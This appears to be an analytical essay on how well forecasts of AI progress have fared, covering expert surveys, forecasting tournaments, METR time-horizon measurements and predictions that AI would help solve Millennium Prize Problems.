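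Armstrong and Sotala based their 2012 paper on a database that researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compiled. It held 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which someone gave a 50% chance of human-level AI, or the median answer from a group of experts. If a person had predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

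Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor, because most people who forecast human-level AI never learn whether they were right. They listed ten conditions that favour good expert judgement and thought that AI forecasters clearly met only one, which is that people expect some errors. Forecasters could have improved their judgement by breaking the problem into parts or making interim predictions that could soon be tested, but surprisingly many relied on little more than a feeling.

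The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts. They concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

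The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a misread spreadsheet column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a person reached a prediction, not whether they were an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Sotala (2016) noted in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find the error only because they had published their data.

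Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although each is small. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it soon. The table does not show which explanation is right or which group was more accurate.

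AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the dataset with 65 predictions, which leaves out duplicates, survey averages and entries collected in a biased way. It also shows that Armstrong's coding rules could date "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

Public predictions are also a skewed sample of opinion, because people with exciting views are more likely to volunteer them. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. The difference may have been much larger in the early years. All six pre-1980 predictions in the cleaned dataset put human-level AI less than thirty years away. But in about 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and *Future Progress in Artificial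 Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports their answers as 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people instead of percentages. Either way, about 70% of the answers were fifty years or more.

That poll weakens the common argument that we should discount the field's present forecasts because it has been so prone to hype, an argument Muehlhauser (2016) set out to examine. Simon and Minsky did promise too much, but most of their colleagues apparently did not. By 2006 many researchers were strongly pessimistic. At a conference that year marking fifty years of AI, 123 people said when they expected machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. 'More than fifty years' was the answer of 41%, and another 41% said never.

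The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 looked much like the rest, and Armstrong and Sotala took this as a sign that newer predictions had the same faults. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed, so the failures had to be short-range predictions. A 2012 forecast of AI in 15 to 25 years gives a date between 2027 and 2037, so it is still too early to call it wrong, even though people had made similar forecasts in every decade.

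### Surveys on which ideas are missing

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people, including the 100 most-cited living authors in AI, and received 170 replies. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Before asking when such a system might exist, they asked respondents to choose one or more approaches that might contribute most to creating it.

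| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms revealed by neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
| Simulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

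Today's leading systems are neural networks trained on huge datasets with very fast hardware. More than a third of respondents, but fewer than half, chose each of these ingredients. The first questionnaires went out in November 2012, weeks after a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

It is harder to say whether the third of experts who expected a completely unknown method were right. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. It could be the missing idea if it counts as a basic new method, but it can also be seen as an improved neural network, which would suggest that the known approach was enough.

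Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the approaches experts thought would contribute to high-level machine intelligence and the dates they gave for it. If experts had based their dates on what they thought was missing, those who expected to need an unknown method should have predicted a longer wait. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Nearly 18% said that no method would ever contribute, but only 4% said that the probability would never reach 50%, so respondents may have answered the two questions without connecting them.

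More recent surveys asked about present methods directly. More than three-quarters of respondents to the AAAI's survey thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, according to Fortune (2025). In another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 27% agreed that existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, while academics and engineers averaged about 2.3 to 2.4.

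The AAAI survey had 475 respondents. Two-thirds worked mainly in academia, and about a fifth were students. Corporate researchers, who have more access to the largest models, made up 19%. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over half answered the questions on reasoning, and 62% of those thought that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. There is no obvious way to check what share of the techniques is symbolic, because a neural network that writes a program and runs it uses both neural and symbolic techniques, and people could divide the credit in many ways.

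"Current approaches" is almost as hard to define. The AAAI study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, just as developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make language models reason through long problems. If a later version of that method produces AGI, people will disagree about whether it is a scaled-up current approach or a new approach.

### The dispute over present methods

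Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, is among the best-known researchers who think that a basic idea is missing. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models), according to Fortune. Sarma and colleagues report that he argues a system that produces text one token at a time has no model of the world, has no grounding in the senses and cannot plan. He proposes training systems to predict abstract features of what they observe instead of the next token. He has since left Meta to start a company to pursue this approach.

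Armstrong and Sotala cite Deutsch's 2012 claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of how people gain knowledge.

LeCun's claim about planning is the easiest of these to test. By May 2026, an Anthropic model could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. Work of that length usually requires some planning, which counts against the view that language models cannot plan at all. It is much less informative about planning in the physical world, where LeCun thinks language models are weakest. He could also reply that developers had done more than "just" scale the models up.

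Those who expect present methods to suffice point to the regular gains from more computing power and data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind wrote that scaling could produce an agent that is capable at many tasks and quickly learns more. *Position* (2026) quotes this and accepts that scaling is effective, but argues that each further increase brings a smaller improvement. It proposes building systems of AI agents instead of relying on a single model. That would be a new way of organizing known parts, but perhaps not a new principle. The sudden speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining since February 2026 is some evidence against the argument that a bottleneck has already arrived.

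Those whom Sarma and colleagues call scaling maximalists expect AGI by the early 2030s, through AI-assisted research as well as continued scaling. Someone can therefore agree with LeCun that an idea is missing and still expect AGI soon, if they think AI systems will help find it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, as Williams reports, shows that AI can help supply an insight when people have already stated the problem. But to find a missing principle of intelligence, a system might first have to work out what the problem is.

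People who think human-level AI needs an undiscovered idea do not necessarily expect it to be far off. In 2024 LeCun said that it would take "several years if not a decade", but that it might take much longer. His early estimate overlaps with the later dates given by people who think no idea is missing, and the two sides disagree more about how to reach human-level AI than about which decade it will arrive in.

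### The expert panel and the laboratory leaders

Surveys of AI researchers have produced inconsistent dates for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in one a year later. The 2023 survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues think the question about labour also involves economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. If they followed that instruction, they gave dates 69 years apart for two nearly identical achievements, and neither date deserves much confidence.

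The Forecasting Research Institute began a more careful survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). They answer a new set of questions each month and explain their reasons. In the first three rounds, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Members of the public also answer, as do superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament.

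Experts give a low, a middle and a high estimate on many LEAP questions, so the organisers can eventually check calibration as well as accuracy. About half the variation in the early forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so technical knowledge of AI does not seem to explain who expects fast progress.

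For questions about the distant future that have no agreed test, LEAP asks its panellists to predict what the panel will later conclude. Their answers are easily mistaken for probabilities of the outcome itself. The first version of the LEAP report said experts gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23% probability, but they had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose that description of the world. An expert certain of that share would have put the probability of a majority choosing it at zero. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

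The AGI question avoids this problem by asking for a probability. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The definition is demanding:

- A commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation.
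- Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance at 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median date of 2047.

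Multiplying the median answers gives a rough overall chance of AGI of 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. With the condition taken into account, the chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

Leaders of AI laboratories give much earlier dates. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In August 2025 he had said five to ten years. On 25 November 2026, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

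Definitions account for some of the gap. Legg has described minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a lower standard than LEAP's requirement of beating the 90th percentile in every desk job at a limited cost. Hassabis, however, means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether one trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. That test is arguably harder than LEAP's standard, since few professionals could pass it, and it would directly measure whether an AI can discover an unknown principle.

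Laboratory leaders, unlike most of the panel, can see unreleased models. They also have a reason to sound optimistic, because such predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, as Fortune notes. The panel's forecast is seven months old. Before the survey closed, one model had almost reached the level on a test of long software tasks that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Legg's forecast can be checked at the start of 2028. If minimal AGI exists by then, LEAP's forecast could still be right, because its experts were asked about something much harder.

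## Forecasts of AI capabilities compared with results, 2021 to 2026

It is too early to score most forecasts of human-level AI, but many forecasts of test scores, milestones and programming speeds can now be compared with results. Since 2021, forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it.

### A contest on mathematics and general knowledge

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published the forecasts made in a contest he had commissioned from the firm Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for prizes by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June 2022.

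| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH: problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to cause mistakes | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The largest error by far was on MATH, where the best published score had been 6.9%. Steinhardt, who had helped create the benchmark, was surprised that the forecasters expected scores above 50% by 2025. AI reached that level three years earlier than they expected.

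This error depended on a single paper. Google researchers announced their model Minerva in the last two days of the forecast period. If the period had ended a week earlier, the best published score would have been under 10%, and the same forecast would have looked slightly too high. Minerva scored 33.6% when it answered each problem once, and 50.3% when the researchers sampled many answers to each problem and took the most common one.

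### Milestones in the surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. The writer Scott Alexander checked their median dates in June 2023 and, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue. The dates in his table suggest eight in the second group, but three of those were late by a year or less. By either count, the researchers erred in both directions, and their date for the history essay was exactly right.

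Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and mostly different researchers. This time Alexander counted nine milestones that came early and none that came late. No milestone could have been late by June 2023, because the earliest median date in the new survey was 2024. The early milestones are more informative, because the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of success so soon.

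If the experts had been well calibrated, at most about three of the 32 milestones should have come that early. If the milestones had been independent, eight or more would have come that early only about 1% of the time. But they were far from independent, since judges credited ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey, with five of the nine. Three others had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher expected this to happen in 2027. Those three answers show that experts did not know the current state of their field, which is a different problem from failing to predict its future.

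The experts also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022 the experts expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds before it reached any other milestone on the list, but it still had not done so a year later.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a reasonable-sounding number of years and repeat it whenever anyone asks. If they did only that, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys, and if they kept to fixed dates and learned nothing new, none would have moved. The dates moved later by a median of three years. If he is right, the 2016 researchers were partly lucky, because their habit of saying "about six years" happened to match what followed.

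A few dates moved a long way in the other direction. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition, in 2051. By 2022 the date was 2027, which was still too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90. The date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, hardly moved in 2022, and then dropped sharply in 2023. Many researchers seem to have reconsidered only after ChatGPT, although much of the progress that made it possible was already public.

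### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much more careful exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and related shorter-term trends. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages and were rewarded both for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other participants' forecasts. By mid-2025, the organisers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions.

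Four of the 38 concerned AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
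| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 by solving five of the six problems. The superforecasters' median forecast for this had been 2035, and the experts' had been 2030.

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate when the experts answered questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

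The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

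The organisers also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule, although they did much better than a sample of the educated public. The median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

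The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast for MATH would have been badly wrong. The comparison suggests that forecasters add little to a trend on ordinary questions, but it does not show that a simple rule would have been the best way to forecast AI.

### A virology test that AI had almost passed

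Of the pessimistic forecasts, one about biology was proved wrong soonest after it was made. In a study published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in virus laboratories. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. Testing done with the help of SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level in April 2025, months after the forecasts.

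The participants were therefore wrong by at least five years about a capability that AI was about to reach. The timing mattered because the median expert thought AI at this level would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. The test result does not confirm this risk forecast. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than helping an inexperienced person do it, so the experts may have overestimated the risk even though they expected AI to pass the test too late.

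### Programmers whom AI slowed down

Experts have also expected too much of AI. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. The programmers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Economics experts predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks instead took 19% longer with AI.

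The estimate's 95% range is wide, from about 2% to 39% longer, but every group's forecast was far outside it. Even after finishing, the programmers thought that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. People can evidently misjudge the effect of a tool they have just used, so experts' intuitions about future tools may be unreliable.

METR reported a follow-up with newer tools in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial appeared to take 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true time saving was probably larger because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore left out some of the work on which AI helped most.

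By the autumn METR was finding large effects, although it was measuring something different. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

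Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, called an AI-driven acceleration of this size very unexpected. In that scenario, AI quickly takes over AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario, and they moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. In August, even the forecaster who expected one soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

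The same scenario had looked too fast a year earlier. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that METR's August 2025 measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5 showed it could complete, with 80% reliability, programming tasks that take people about 25 minutes. A reader replied that the curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year. In April 2026, the measured length was still only an hour and a half.

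### Forecasts of METR's time horizon

METR's time-horizon measure allows a direct comparison of expert forecasts with a trend. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds with a given reliability. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it estimates how long people take to complete each of its tasks, which are mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the logarithm of that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is where it crosses 80%.

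In spring 2026, participants in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute reports that the panel's three groups gave similar answers. The table compares these with the baseline extrapolated at the doubling rates that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January. Those rates are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons.

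| Source of the forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 3.0 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days, the trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days, the trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days, the trend since 2024 | 11 hours |

The experts' median forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the long-run trend and barely reflects the faster growth of the previous two years.

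On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That was already 91% of the experts' median forecast for December. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimated that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer because of errors in the human times. This would raise the May figure to 3.7 hours, above the experts' median, but METR was very unsure of the correction.

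METR has since changed its tasks, because the best models could do nearly all the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. LEAP asked about 80% reliability, so the 27-hour figure does not answer its question. But if the 80% horizon has also doubled every 3.6 months since May, it reached nearly 11 hours by late November, three times the experts' median.

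Someone who followed the trend closely could still make mistakes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20, but Cotra had raised the figure because progress seemed to be speeding up. Within weeks, METR estimated that a new Anthropic model had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra judged the January forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

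The November result of 27 hours is much closer to the original forecast than to the corrected one. The comparison is imperfect because the new tasks are harder, and Cotra was forecasting performance on tasks like the old ones. Still, it suggests that forecasters can react too strongly to one noisy measurement, even when they are right about the general direction.

Another forecaster expected too much in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good reasons to think models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August of that year. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, but the large jump he had thought plausible did not happen.

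### How much a time horizon measures

Extrapolating a trend is a useful alternative to expert judgement only if equal proportional increases represent similar progress throughout. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that time horizons do not quite meet this condition. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth between 2023 and 2025 may reflect models passing through this easier range, which is a reason for caution in projecting that growth forward.

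The growth rate is still more certain than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A systematic error in those times could, however, change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Whether forecasts of METR's measure apply to ordinary work is much less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI on their own research tasks. An estimate for September 2026, reconstructed from a general index of AI capability, puts the horizon at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which would make the horizons on the companies' own tasks about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

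Some of that gap comes from the reconstruction. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, and METR's 50% figure two months later was only 27 hours, though on harder tasks. Critics have replied to Naam that some real tasks are impossible, which lowers the success rate of any system or person. But a much smaller gap would still matter. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do worse on messier ones. Experts who underestimated AI's test scores may therefore have been closer to right about its usefulness, and the 2025 programming trial suggests that some expected too much of it.

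### New methods, more computing power and neglected trends

Some of the misses followed the arrival of new methods. When Steinhardt's contestants made their forecasts in 2021, researchers had not yet published chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, or shown how much a vote among many such answers helps. Minerva used both methods. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model in September 2024, two years after the XPT, and reasoning models then won the Olympiad golds and passed the virology test. The acceleration that Epoch AI found with these models also suggests that new methods mattered. It occurred in subjects that laboratories had deliberately targeted.

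Whether these methods count as unknown principles depends on how basic a principle has to be. Training by reward was decades old, and chain-of-thought prompting needs no new theory or equipment, so nobody had to discover anything comparable to nuclear fission. But a forecaster in 2022 had no record of reasoning models to extrapolate from, and a list of known ways to improve AI would probably have left them out or given them little weight.

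Forecasters also underestimated computing power, which was easier to foresee. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' by 6% to 20%, while Epoch estimated 34% to 91%. Growth of 10% a year raises spending by a third in three years, while growth of 91% multiplies it by seven. Both groups also expected algorithms to improve more slowly than Epoch did. The experts' initial forecasts of computing power were much higher than the superforecasters', but the experts lowered them after the two groups exchanged arguments, which seems to have made them less accurate.

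A third cause was that forecasters failed to follow trends that anyone could see. On Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast the same questions, the predicted date for a fairly undemanding form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, rose again, and then fell sharply in April 2022. Alexander reports that many users attributed the 2022 drop to Google's PaLM, a larger language model that mostly confirmed published scaling laws. One user conceded that the results had been predictable but said that they still removed uncertainty. If the users had believed the trend in 2021, PaLM should hardly have changed their minds. LEAP's experts made a similar error four years later, when they forecast that the time horizon would keep growing at its old rate.

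Trend extrapolation is therefore a strong alternative to expert judgement on AI, but since 2024 it has also tended to underestimate progress. In one case, researchers measured how well models perform when they must answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that the 50% horizon under this restriction could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. There was no sign of this change in trend in the earlier data.

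Forecasters can try to anticipate such changes, though they may be wrong about the direction. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once training by reward took up a sizeable part of the computing budget. METR's November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is also about a tenfold increase each year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10), so it shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

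### Many questions, few independent tests

The misses on AI look overwhelming when simply added up, but many of them measure the same thing. If *n* forecast errors are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.7, the four AI questions in the XPT are worth 4/3.1, or about 1.3.

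The strength of the evidence that the experts understood AI better than the superforecasters depends on whether the four results were independent. If they were, the experts gave the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour. If all four followed from one underlying advance, the evidence is closer to that of a single question, on which the experts gave between two and four times as much. Both ratios favour the experts, but the smaller one could easily reflect a general readiness to expect rapid change, like the one that misled them about carbon capture.

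The forecasting exercises also overlap. MATH and MMLU appeared in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT. ChatGPT met five of Grace's milestones at once, and the results on the Olympiad, the virology test and the time horizons all depended heavily on reasoning models. The dozens of misses may therefore amount to only two or three separate surprises: how capable larger language models would become in 2022, how much reasoning would improve them from late 2024, and perhaps the further acceleration of 2026. Each time, AI was more capable than most forecasters expected. But if each surprise were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

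## Forecasts that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2025, many forecasters doubted that AI would soon help solve a Millennium Prize Problem because they thought a solution would need a deep new concept, but AI helped solve two the following year. These forecasts are better evidence of how well experts judge undiscovered knowledge than underestimates of AI's test scores, because the people who underestimated the scores seldom said whether they thought a principle was missing.

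The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* summarizes them. The Riemann hypothesis concerns prime numbers, and the Navier–Stokes problem concerns the flow of water and air. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The Poincaré and Hodge conjectures are about shapes, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture is about the solutions of certain equations, and the Yang–Mills problem is about the theory of elementary particles. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only the Poincaré conjecture.

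The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problems as ones that "challenge us to develop new structures and methods". Williams reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao was similarly fairly sure that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

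LEAP asked its panel whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

| Deadline | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Highest tenth of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 3–20% | 45% or more |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 10–50% | 65% or more |
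| End of 2040 | 60% | 30–81% | 95% or more |

The superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Few of the experts are likely to have worked on any of these problems, given how LEAP chose its panel.

The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what the problems' history suggests. Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. A rate based on one success is very uncertain, but the comparison suggests the median expert expected AI to make little difference before 2030.

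Forecasters who gave low probabilities often wrote that the problems required "deep conceptual breakthroughs". One specialist thought AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only results that a leading mathematician would find very easy. Others said AI would first need an entirely new architecture. A few doubted that training by reward could take AI beyond human experts, because somebody has to create problems with answers that can be scored. Forecasters in this group were also unimpressed by the Olympiad gold medals, because Olympiad problems are meant for gifted students to solve in an afternoon with known techniques.

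One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was nowhere near contributing "anything serious" on the problems.

Forecasters who gave high probabilities mostly thought that better versions of existing language models would be enough, especially with help from mathematicians and proof-checking software. They saw the Olympiad medals as a sign of fast progress and pointed out that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answers. They also relied on Demis Hassabis's prediction in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Forecasters who gave low probabilities generally did not mention the prediction or dismissed it as self-promotion by the company.

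Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP study, put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem at 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. In the Forecasting Research Institute interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explained that the Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after publication before it considers a solution. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, and he put the chance of that close to zero. He also noted that the problems were about 100 years old on average and that mathematicians had solved only one.

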